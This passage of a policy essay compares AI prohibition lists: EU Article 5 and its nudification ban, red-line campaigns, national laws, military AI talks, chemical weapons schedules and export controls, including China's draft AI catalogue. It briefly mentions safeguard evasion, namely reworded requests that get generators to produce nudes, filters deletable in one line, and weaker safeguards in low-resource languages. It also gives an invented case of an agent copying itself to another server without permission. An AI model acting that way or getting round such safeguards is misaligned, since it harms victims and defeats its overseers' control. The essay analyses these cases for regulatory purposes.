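A general image generator with filters is harder to judge. Almost any capable generator could undress people in photographs if nothing stopped it, so compliance depends on the provider's safeguards. Suppose assessors upload photographs of adult volunteers and try 500 differently worded requests. One generator produces two nudes, and its provider blocks the successful wording the next day. Another produces 150, and its provider replies that its terms of service forbid such use. The second provider is almost certainly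 in breach. William Fry observes that a provider relying on contract terms alone would struggle to show adequate safeguards, since the recitals list usage restrictions as only one of several measures. The first provider probably complies, but the text sets no acceptable failure rate.

The law is uncertain for open-weight image models. The AI Act exempts some open-source systems from other duties, but Alexandersson points out that the exemption does not cover prohibited practices. He also sees a gap, because the ban applies to AI *systems* and a file of weights may not be one until somebody adds software to run it. In his view, a person who modifies a general model and offers a finished undressing tool can fall under the ban, but it is less clear that publishing the weights does.

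If a court decides that the release does count as a system, the result may depend on the developer's safeguards. A model that has none and draws realistic nudes of a named person as soon as someone installs it probably breaches the ban. If a model has a filter that any user can switch off by deleting one line of code, its developer is also at risk, because deleting a line hardly looks like "significant technical modification". If a developer removed nude pictures from the training data, and the model draws bodies badly until someone trains it further on thousands of new nude pictures, the developer has a good argument that the person who did the extra training is responsible.

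Correcting misuse is also difficult once users have downloaded the model. The recitals account for this by requiring corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider distributes the system, "such as open-source releases". This protects volunteers and small developers from an impossible duty. It also means the law may allow misuse of a downloaded model to continue when it would require an online service to stop the same misuse.

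The European Commission may settle some of these points. Its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that it published draft guidelines on the two bans on 2 December and will take comments until 8 January 2027. The draft supplements the Commission's 2025 guidelines on the other prohibited practices, which the Commission describes as non-binding, leaving final interpretation to the EU's Court of Justice. For now, a developer of an open-weight model who wants certainty would do best to make the prohibited output hard to obtain even after someone removes the filters.

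### Banning an ability without banning its good uses

The main objection to capability bans is that a banned ability usually has good uses too. A model that can draw a realistic naked body can help a surgeon show a patient the likely result of breast reconstruction. A model that understands how viruses infect cells can help design a vaccine. If regulators forbid these abilities, surgeons and vaccine researchers lose them along with abusers.

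A conditional prohibition avoids much of this loss. It forbids releasing a model with a certain ability unless stated safeguards are in place. The EU ban works this way for general image tools, and its recitals expressly leave room for medical images and for apps that let shoppers try on clothes. Similarly, OpenAI may release a model that reaches its High level for cyberattacks once the required safeguards are ready.

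Conditional prohibitions also have drawbacks. A company that fears a large fine may block far more than the law requires, and a filter that blocks every image of a naked breast will also block a leaflet showing how to check for breast cancer. Disputes also shift from whether a model has the ability to whether its safeguards are good enough, which can be just as hard to settle.

The tolerable failure rate depends on the harm. Suppose people make ten million harmful requests a year and the safeguards stop all but one in 100,000, so that 100 succeed. If the requests are for fake nudes, up to 100 people suffer a serious wrong, but platforms can take the pictures down and courts can award damages. If they are for complete instructions for making a pathogen that could start a pandemic, one success might cause more deaths than the model's good uses would prevent. Conditional prohibitions therefore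 suit most dual-use abilities. An outright ban on public release makes sense for the few abilities where a single failure could be catastrophic, perhaps with access for vetted laboratories so that vaccine research can continue.

### Naming cases when the variants are endless

Another objection is that a list names particular cases, and people can always invent a harmful variant that isn't on it. The Grok episode gives this objection some support. The EU adopted its list of prohibited practices in 2024 and within two years had to add an entry for a kind of abuse that the list did not name.

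How soon an entry becomes outdated depends partly on what it names. The table compares three ways to write the same prohibition. The first names a technique: "No app may remove clothing from photographs of people." The second names only a broad harm: "AI must not produce harmful sexual content." The third, the EU's approach in point (ba), names a result, a victim and the absence of consent. In the first four cases, the colleague has not consented.

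| Case | Names a technique | Names a broad harm | Names a result and a victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing a photograph of a colleague | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Creating a new nude picture from her face | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cloning her voice for a sexually explicit recording | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Replacing her clothes with a bikini | Forbidden | Unclear | Allowed |
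| A shop's app that swaps a customer's coat for a dress | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| An explicit novel about invented adults | Allowed | Unclear | Allowed |

The rule against a technique is easy to apply, but it misses two obvious variants and forbids a harmless shopping app. The rule against a broad harm covers the variants, but assessors would have to argue about whether it also covers novels. The EU's wording is better than either because it would still apply if somebody invented a new way to make such pictures. Its weakness is that a picture of the victim in a bikini is not the result the drafters described, though the victim may be just as distressed.

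The drafters could add a catch-all clause that forbids any other sexualised depiction made to degrade a real person. This would cover the bikini picture and be fair to users, who know whether they are trying to humiliate someone. But a developer can't know the intentions of millions of customers and would have to guess which swimwear pictures to block. A catch-all clause therefore works best against people who intend the harm, while developers of general tools need a more exact description of what their systems must not produce.

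The EU's foreseeability test offers those developers a middle course. It covers foreseeable routes to a prohibited picture without naming every product or trick, so a provider can't excuse itself by saying that the law never mentioned a particular wording. Online service providers are well placed to apply it because they often see new forms of misuse in their logs before regulators hear of them. The test can extend a list to new ways of causing a harm already on it, but a new kind of harm, like the bikini pictures, still needs a new entry.

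## What existing and proposed AI lists forbid, and where they agree

The argument for a shared list assumes that regulators and experts already agree on a core set of prohibitions. Comparing the lists they have written is a first check on that assumption. Drafters could start from any entries that most of the lists contain, but would have to choose between the lists if they have little in common.

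### The EU's eight original practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. It has also banned fake intimate images and child sexual abuse material since December 2026.

| Practice | Main limit or exception |
|---|---|
| Using subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
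| Exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation to distort their behaviour | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Social scoring, which means rating people over time on their behaviour or personality and treating them worse because of it | Applies only if the treatment occurs in an unrelated context, or is unjustified or disproportionate |
| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits |
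| Building facial recognition databases from images on the internet or security cameras | Applies only to untargeted collection |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| Sorting individuals by biometric data, such as their faces, to infer race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Allows labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data, including by police |
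| Using live facial recognition and similar tools in public places for law enforcement | Allows searches for certain victims and missing people, prevention of imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and searches for suspects in listed serious crimes |

Many ordinary cases depend on these limits. A city might score its residents on parking fines and complaints from neighbours. If it used the score to refuse a family a nursery place, it would breach the ban on social scoring, because parking has nothing to do with childcare. It probably wouldn't breach the ban by refusing a parking permit to someone with ten unpaid parking fines.

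The European Commission's 2025 guidelines draw similar distinctions. Under the ban on inferring emotions, a call centre may not use voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may track its customers'. Calling the system a health measure doesn't exempt the employer, because the guidelines don't accept general stress monitoring as a medical or safety use. The ban doesn't cover software that infers an employee's mood only from the words of her emails, because written text is not biometric data.

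Before police use live facial recognition in a public place, national law must also allow it, and a court or an independent authority must give permission. In an emergency, police can start without permission but must ask for it within 24 hours.

Only the entry on facial recognition databases comes close to being a red line. The other seven forbid a practice under stated conditions. They also mostly concern how companies and public authorities treat people, and a fairly simple system could breach them. None mentions biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over an AI system, which are central to many developers' frontier safety frameworks. The AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce those dangers. The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

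### What campaigners, experts and UNESCO want to forbid

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* focuses much more on these severe dangers. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the campaign at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 and manage it. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including former heads of state and Nobel Prize winners. The signatories asked governments to agree on international red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026.

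The campaign doesn't endorse a particular list, but it gives ten examples. Six are limits on use, such as a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. The other four concern what AI systems can do, such as copying or greatly improving themselves without human authorisation. The organisers also held six workshops in five countries and report that the same six domains came up every time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
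- loss of control, where people can't reliably correct an AI system or shut it down
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

One of the six workshops took place in London on 4 December 2025, at the seventh Athens Roundtable, The Future Society's annual conference on AI and the law. The conference drew more than 140 people, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness* (2026). The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session there, in which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks nobody should ever permit. They came from governments, AI companies, universities, civil society and international bodies. The seven domains they named cover the campaign's six and add human rights and justice,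 and autonomous control of critical infrastructure such as power grids.

The 2021 *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, says that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. All 193 member states adopted it, far more governments than have accepted any other AI prohibition described here. But it isn't binding, and the United States was not a UNESCO member at the time.

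Some human rights organisations want international red lines that more closely resemble UNESCO's. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) calls for bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, predictive policing, and AI designed to manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. The group argues that these bans would create no new obligations, because international human rights law already requires states to show that such interference with people's rights is lawful, necessary and proportionate.

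### Where the lists overlap

The table compares these five lists. "Example only" means that the Global Call mentions the ban as a possible red line but does not include it among its six domains.

| Domain | EU, Article 5 | UNESCO's two bans | Global Call | Athens Roundtable | Global Partners Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Children's safety | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
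| Mass surveillance | Partly | Yes | Example only | Under human rights | Yes |
| Social scoring | Yes | Yes | Example only | Not by name | Yes |
| Predictive policing | Partly | No | No | Not by name | Yes |
| Sorting people by biometric traits | Yes | No | No | Under human rights | Not by name |
| Inferring emotions at work or school | Yes | No | No | Not by name | No |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
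| Offensive cyber capabilities | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Autonomous control of critical infrastructure | No | No | Under cyber | Yes | No |

No domain is a full entry on all five lists. Mass surveillance comes closest if the campaign's example counts, and manipulation and children's safety are on every list except UNESCO's. Social scoring is on three lists, or four if that example counts. The weapons, cyber and control domains are only on the Global Call and Athens Roundtable lists, and only the EU's list bans inferring emotions at work.

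Those two lists are not independent evidence of agreement, because The Future Society helped to produce both and the Athens session was one of the campaign's six workshops. The organisers say that the six domains came up "independently" at each workshop, but the same campaign convened every workshop, and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI red lines probably already take catastrophic risks seriously. A medical association or a police authority might have produced a different list.

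Searching for common ground can also shorten a list. Participants in the Athens session judged a red line on human rights and justice necessary, but that domain is not among the six on which the campaign reports convergence. If the organisers kept only the domains that came up at every workshop, surveillance would have been left out even if participants at just one workshop hadn't raised it.

### The complaint about surveillance and discrimination

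Human rights groups consider this a serious omission. A list of dangerous capabilities can leave out a police force that uses ordinary facial recognition to follow protesters, or an employer whose software marks down applicants from one ethnic group. Neither needs a very capable model. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) summarises a meeting of 180 people in Geneva on 8 July 2026, where participants in a session on red lines wanted the discussion to start from human rights law and the experience of affected communities. They urged policymakers to act on harms already documented by researchers instead of waiting for scientific consensus. In another session, a network of researchers from the global South argued that work on AI safety concentrates on what frontier models can do and neglects the conditions in which people use them. For example, users can get round a model's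 safeguards much more easily in languages with little training data.

The complaint is fair about the six domains but less fair about the whole campaign, which includes mass surveillance and social scoring among its ten examples. None of the ten directly addresses discrimination.

Adding mass surveillance to a shared list would be useful, but the ban would restrain the governments writing the list, whereas a ban on helping with nerve agents mainly protects governments and their citizens from criminals and terrorists. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* mentions a recent dispute of this kind, in which Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Those limits bound only Anthropic. A shared ban would also have applied to any company the department asked next, but the US government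 would have had to agree to it.

### What twenty jurisdictions have made law

Campaigners can name a domain that no government has a rule on. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) looked for rules in the European Union and nineteen countries and territories, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the United Kingdom. None of the twenty has a company that trains frontier models, so each has to govern models built by companies elsewhere.

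Five researchers searched official texts up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that addressed general-purpose AI. They copied each relevant provision and recorded whether it was binding, whom it addressed and what it forbade. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded a confirmed absence, so readers can distinguish a country without a rule from one that nobody checked. Outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers used AI tools to help extract much of the material.

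The researchers found 127 prohibitions and sorted them by what they target:

| Target | Number | Share that is binding |
|---|---|---|
| A use of AI | 90 | About half |
| A capability | 24 | About a fifth |
| A harmful outcome | 13 | Not stated |

Bans on uses outnumbered bans on capabilities by almost four to one, and by about nine to one among binding rules (roughly 45 to 5). No prohibition set a capability threshold for taking effect. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national law fits poorly with an international debate focused on capabilities, and that negotiators would find little existing practice to build on where the potential harm is greatest.

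The gap is widest for the most severe dangers. The researchers found one prohibition on AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capabilities. They found more on loss of control, but nearly three quarters of those came from the United Arab Emirates, mainly from non-binding ethics documents.

The surveillance rules had the opposite problem. The Athens domains covered 54% of the 127 prohibitions, while the campaign's six covered only 43%. Much of the difference came from twelve provisions on surveillance, nine of which didn't fit any of the six domains. Eight of those nine were provisions on biometric surveillance from Article 5 of the AI Act, which are separate from the Act's eight original practices. A negotiator who worked only from the six domains would therefore leave out the largest body of binding AI prohibitions in the study.

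The study gives weaker evidence of disagreement than these figures suggest. It left out general laws that don't mention AI, so a country that bans making nerve agents could still count as having no AI prohibition on chemical weapons. It excluded defence and national security, where rules on cyberattacks and autonomous weapons are most likely to be. Its sample also left out the United States and China, where companies train most of the leading models. A country with no frontier developer has little reason to ban the training or release of a dangerous model, since no company within its borders could breach the rule. The governments may therefore agree that such models are dangerous and still have no law about them.

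Even so, judging by the figures, a shared list probably could not simply copy what regulators already do. Drafters could start from law that is in force for social scoring or manipulation, but they would mostly have to start from company frameworks and expert proposals for biological weapons and loss of control.

The absolute prohibitions were the least specific about how to detect a breach, and 27 of the 39 gave no method. Only about eight of all 127 prohibitions named a monitor other than the organisation they regulated.

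### What governments have agreed on military AI

Governments have held separate talks on military AI, which the AI Act and the twenty-jurisdiction study leave out. In February 2026, a summit in Spain on responsible military AI produced a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and clear chains of command. Asia Financial reports that 35 of the 85 countries present signed it. Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed it, but the United States and China did not.

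Around 60 countries, including the United States but not China, had endorsed a more modest blueprint at earlier summits. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, which may help explain why support shrank. Tension between the United States and its European allies also made some countries hesitate.

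Talks on lethal autonomous weapons have gone on much longer. About 100 countries favour regulating weapons that operate with little or no human oversight, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries had proposed starting negotiations on rules. The conference agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

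The United States and China have made some progress between themselves. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Xi met Donald Trump in September 2026, the Chinese government said in its account of the meeting that the two countries could work together to prevent misuse of AI, as Stan (2026) reports in *‘Always under human control’*. The American government used the term "super intelligence" rather than AI in its own account, and a Chinese spokesperson said that China respected this choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

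Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that they had agreed to involve humans in military decisions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the agreement from the same interview. In one, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes. In the other, "no major military operation" should begin without a human. The first version forbids an officer from launching a swarm of drones that then choose their own targets, while the second may allow it.

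The Chinese account was more general. Xinhua reported that Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. The statements suggest that the two governments share a concern, but an assessor would have no agreed text to apply.

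### Whether governments will meet the campaign's deadline

The Global Call's organisers hoped that governments would endorse a first set of red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance would produce a document summarising clear and verifiable red lines in July. Under their plan, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations by the end of the year or a group of willing states would launch them. This was more modest than the campaign's main demand for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, because negotiations would only have started by then.

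Governments have not kept to the plan. After the India summit, Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was "drifting into a void". The Global Dialogue drew about 2,200 participants from more than 100 countries, but it does not appear to have produced a list of red lines. According to Global Network Initiative's summary of the July meeting in Geneva, people there were still calling for agreed red lines and wanted "mechanisms and outcomes" before the next Dialogue.

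In November, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance that Russia had proposed with Belarus, North Korea and others. The campaign had wanted a different resolution. According to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), the draft calls for wider access to AI for developing countries and opposes its monopolisation by a few companies and states. It excludes military uses. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing the UN, gives the vote as 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, while CNews counts 42 abstentions. The full Assembly will consider the draft in December.

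The United States and China, which have the most advanced AI companies, also disagree about whether to have global rules at all. At the UN Security Council in September, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. In November, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", as VOA reports. With less than a month left, the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. A smaller group of countries could still announce negotiations, but binding the companies whose models matter most would be hard without the United States.

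### Agreement on a heading and disagreement on the rule

Governments can also agree to the same phrase but mean different things by it, and "meaningful human control" is the best-known example. Tianjiao Jiang, a professor at Fudan University, wants the United States and China to define the phrase together, so that neither can use it to justify more machine autonomy than the other expects. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes his proposal, which came out of a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts.

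An army might require an officer to approve every target its software selects. If the software proposes 60 targets an hour, the officer has a minute to examine each one. If it proposes 600, she has six seconds and can do little more than press a button. One government may say she still has control at that rate because she can refuse, while another may say she has none because she can't check anything. Both can sign a declaration in favour of meaningful human control without changing what they do.

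The same thing happens outside the military, where Schwab and colleagues found four approaches to loss of control with no common threshold or trigger. The table applies these approaches to an invented case in which an AI agent copies itself to another server without permission during a test. The agent does not harm or deceive anyone.

| Source of the rule | Approach | Does the copying breach it? |
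|---|---|---|
| Ethics documents in the United Arab Emirates | AI must not hurt or deceive people autonomously | Probably not |
| New South Wales' assessment framework for government AI | Limits on self-replication, with a way to switch the system off at once | Probably |
| India's AI governance guidelines | A human must approve critical actions | Only if the copying counts as critical |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | The developer must not proceed while the risk is unacceptable | Only if the developer carried on |

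Manipulation, which is on four of the five lists, has the same weakness. The EU's ban can apply to a chatbot that tricks one pensioner into handing over her savings. The Global Call's example wouldn't, because it concerns systems that persuade better than human experts and manipulate large populations at once. A system that changed a million votes with misleading messages would fit the Global Call's example if it persuaded better than human experts. To apply the EU's ban, a regulator would also have to show that the system had significantly harmed the voters or someone else, or was likely to.

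These examples don't prove that regulators would disagree about most cases, and the published lists can't settle the question because most of them name domains without defining them. A direct test would be to give regulators and professional bodies in several countries the same hundred descriptions of AI systems and ask each which ones it would forbid. They might agree on ninety, which would be plenty for a shared list.

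Narrower wording leaves less room for such disputes. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, proposes that only humans have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Investigators would still have to find out who or what started an attack, but they would not have to decide what "meaningful" means. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposal.

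## Lists set by states for weapons and exports

Governments have kept shared lists of dangerous chemicals and sensitive goods for decades. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 member states and its own inspectors. Export control groups have no treaty or inspectors. Their members agree on lists, which each government enforces through its own licensing law. In October 2026 China proposed adding AI models to its national export list.

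### How the Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. It forbids states from developing, making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons, or helping anyone else do so, and requires them to make the same acts crimes under national law. Its Annex on Chemicals contains three lists, called schedules. A chemical's schedule depends on how dangerous it is as a weapon or as an ingredient of one, and on how much ordinary industry needs it.

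| Schedule | What puts a chemical on it | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It has been a weapon or could easily become one, and has little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulfur mustard | A state may hold one tonne in total, for research, medicine or protection |
| 2 | It is a significant danger, and industry doesn't make it in large quantities | Amiton, BZ | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
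| 3 | It is a danger, but industry may make it in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year |

States send these declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Its inspectors visit the larger plants, compare the records with the equipment and may take samples. They also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals, because a factory that makes pesticides might be able to switch to nerve agents. Any member state can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site in another, but none did in the convention's first 25 years.

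States use the schedules to decide what to declare, and inspectors use them to decide where to look, but the schedules don't define what a chemical weapon is. Under the convention's *general purpose criterion*, every toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds it in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, and waterworks use it every day, but dropping cylinders of it on a town breaks the convention. OPCW investigators concluded that Syria's air force did this at Saraqib and Douma in 2018.

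### The Novichok amendment

On 4 March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Both survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died in July after handling a perfume bottle that contained the poison.

The schedules listed no Novichok agents at the time. The attack was still illegal under the general purpose criterion, but no state had to declare a laboratory that made these agents, and the one-tonne limit didn't apply to them. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia followed with its own. The member states adopted both on 27 November 2019, and the changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack. They were the first additions to the schedules since the convention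 began.

The amendment added two families of Novichok agents, one individual agent and a group of chemicals called carbamates. Each family entry describes a molecular structure in which certain parts may vary, so a chemist can't evade it with a trivial change. But in August 2020 someone poisoned the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a substance that the OPCW found was similar to the new entries but not on the list. Once again, only the general purpose criterion covered the weapon.

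### How export control groups agree on a list

In 1985, Australia called the first meeting of what became the Australia Group, after Iraq had bought ingredients for chemical weapons from ordinary commercial suppliers. The group now consists of 42 countries and the European Union, and lists chemicals, pathogens, toxins and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. The Wassenaar Arrangement began in 1996 and has 42 members. It covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses.

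Both groups decide by consensus, and neither can bind its members, so the agreed entries take effect through members' own laws. The European Union copies them into an annex of its dual-use regulation, and the United States adds them to its Commerce Control List. A company that wants to export a listed item asks its own government for a licence. Two governments can read the same entry and reach different decisions about the same customer. Australia Group members therefore promise to consult a member that has refused an export before they approve essentially the same one, so that a customer can't simply try the next country.

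Consensus also gives every member a veto. Russia has blocked many new Wassenaar entries since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Other members have responded by adopting matching controls outside the arrangement on quantum computers and other technologies.

Most entries define an item by technical parameters. The Australia Group's entry on chemical reaction vessels covers those that hold more than 100 and less than 20,000 litres and have inner surfaces made of certain corrosion-resistant materials. A customs officer can check both properties without knowing what the buyer plans to make. Members' laws also contain catch-all clauses, which require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows it is meant for a weapon.

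China uses parameters in the same way in its export controls on legged robots, announced on 30 November 2026. According to the official text in ITHome's *商务部、海关总署对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制，12 月 29 日起实施* (2026), a walking robot needs an export licence if it has any one of seven features, such as a top speed of at least 20 km/h or the ability to climb over a 30 cm obstacle. A manufacturer could stay below the speed threshold by building a robot with a top speed of 19 km/h. But exporters of robots just below the thresholds must put the exact figures on the customs form, so officials can see who is designing products to stay off the list.

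### What the entry on intrusion software did to security research

Parameters work less well for software, as Wassenaar members discovered after adding an entry on "intrusion software" in December 2013. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. The entry defined intrusion software as software designed to evade or defeat a device's protections and then take data from it or make its programs follow outside instructions. It controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it. The drafters left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled to try to spare ordinary researchers.

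The control on technology for developing intrusion software caused most of the trouble. A researcher who finds a flaw in a phone usually writes a short program to prove that the flaw can be exploited, then sends the manufacturer an explanation. That explanation can count as controlled technology, and emailing it to a manufacturer in another country is an export. If the researcher has to wait six weeks for a licence, the phone's owners stay exposed for six more weeks.

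The US Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement the entry in May 2015 and abandoned that version after security companies and researchers objected in hundreds of comments. The same year, Hewlett-Packard withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo because the controls were difficult to comply with. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members excluded from the controls technology that people exchange to report flaws or respond to attacks. The United States published its own version in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original entry. The total damage to research is unknown because there is no record of the flaws that people decided not to report.

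The drafters had described a technique that both attackers and defenders use. The 2017 exceptions repaired much of the damage because they depended on the purpose of the exchange. Security researchers had explained the problem as soon as they read the text, so consulting them before 2013 would probably have been easier.

### China's proposal to control AI exports

China belongs to neither group and has its own catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad, or may send only with a licence. The government first published the catalogue in 2001 and revised it in 2008, 2020, 2023 and July 2025, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls*. On 16 October 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions, 23 of which concern AI, in Announcement No. 48. The commerce ministry told reporters about earlier consultations with research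 institutes, industry associations and major companies.

In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six AI entries that are proposed export bans and 17 that would require a licence. The table combines this account with *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), by the international firm Akin. Recall here means the share of fakes that a system catches.

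| Technology | Proposed rule | What brings it under the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that generate malicious code and alter it to evade detection | Ban | Set performance levels, and the ability to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems |
| High-performance AI agents | Ban | Use in the same sensitive settings |
| Models trained on China's "core data" | Ban | Providing the model as a service |
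| Systems that verify whether media is authentic, for risks from cross-border data transfers | Ban | At least 95% accuracy and recall |
| Systems that detect AI-generated media | Licence | At least 98% accuracy and recall |
| AI-assisted discovery of software flaws | Licence | Set benchmark results |
| Models trained on China's "important data" | Licence | Providing the model as a service, with exceptions for public data and for a share of up to 0.1% under further conditions |
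| Weights, source code and architecture of large models | Licence | At least 10²⁶ operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten |

China's internet regulator broadly defines important data as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

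Several entries in the draft have little to do with danger. They include systems that detect fake videos, which mostly protect people, as well as chip designs and software for running more than 10,000 AI chips together. ChinaTalk's newsletter analysis of the draft, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), separates the controls that protect Chinese intellectual property from those that protect state security. Someone compiling a list of harmful capabilities could use the entry on malicious code but would have to leave out much of the rest.

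### What the thresholds for large models would catch

The entry on large models applies if a model passes any of its three thresholds. A developer knows a model's training computation and parameter count, but the model can pass one of these thresholds and not the other. ChinaTalk, citing estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four, however, had more than 2 trillion parameters.

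The difference comes partly from a design called a mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each piece of text. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter for each token, or fragment of a word. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them at a time and trains on 30 trillion tokens. Training it takes 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³), or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. If it used all its parameters every time, training would take 3.6 × 10²⁶ operations and exceed the threshold. A limit on parameter count covers both versions, but developers choose how many parameters a model has and might release one with 1.9 trillion to stay under the limit.

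The top-ten threshold is much vaguer. According to ChinaTalk, a note in the draft refers to public rankings by mainstream testing organisations and large platforms, on measures that include overall performance, number of uses, safety and training efficiency, but it doesn't name a ranking body. If a model comes ninth in one ranking and fourteenth in another, its developer may be unable to tell before applying whether it needs a licence. One advantage over the fixed numbers is that old models drop out of the top ten without anyone revising the catalogue.

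### Who could still use a restricted model abroad

The draft's controls depend on how a company delivers a restricted model as much as on the model's abilities. According to the commerce ministry's answers, foreign customers may use the model through an app, a website or a direct connection to the company's servers without an export licence. Installing it on infrastructure abroad counts as an export, but the company could get an automatic licence if it uses its own overseas cloud. The US government briefly took a broader view in June 2026, when it treated foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's hosted models as an export (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

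The Chinese distinction makes sense for protecting trade secrets, because a customer who sends questions to a server never receives the weights. But it leaves a large gap in preventing misuse, since a criminal abroad who wants help with a cyberattack needs only the answers. The export list would not stop him, though the developer's own refusals and account checks might.

The draft's treatment of open weights also fits commercial aims better than safety. It exempts AI technology that is already public, and it gives companies that want to open-source restricted AI technology an automatic licence almost as soon as they file. ChinaTalk points out that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. A list meant to prevent misuse would be strictest about open release, since nobody can recall the copies.

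Only part of the announcement has legal force so far. Since 16 October, companies have had to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it to foreigners or come under foreign control. The bans and licence requirements are still a draft. Comments closed on 15 November, and *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a later commentary in the state-run Global Times, still described the additions as proposed. The ministries do not appear to have adopted them by early December. That delay is not unusual, since the July 2025 revision came about six months after its draft.

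### What carries over from chemicals to AI

A chemical schedule hardly needs to specify test conditions. When the OPCW takes a sample, it can send parts of it to two laboratories in different countries, and both should find the same molecule. Two laboratories can disagree about the same AI model, however, unless the list entry specifies the conditions for testing it.

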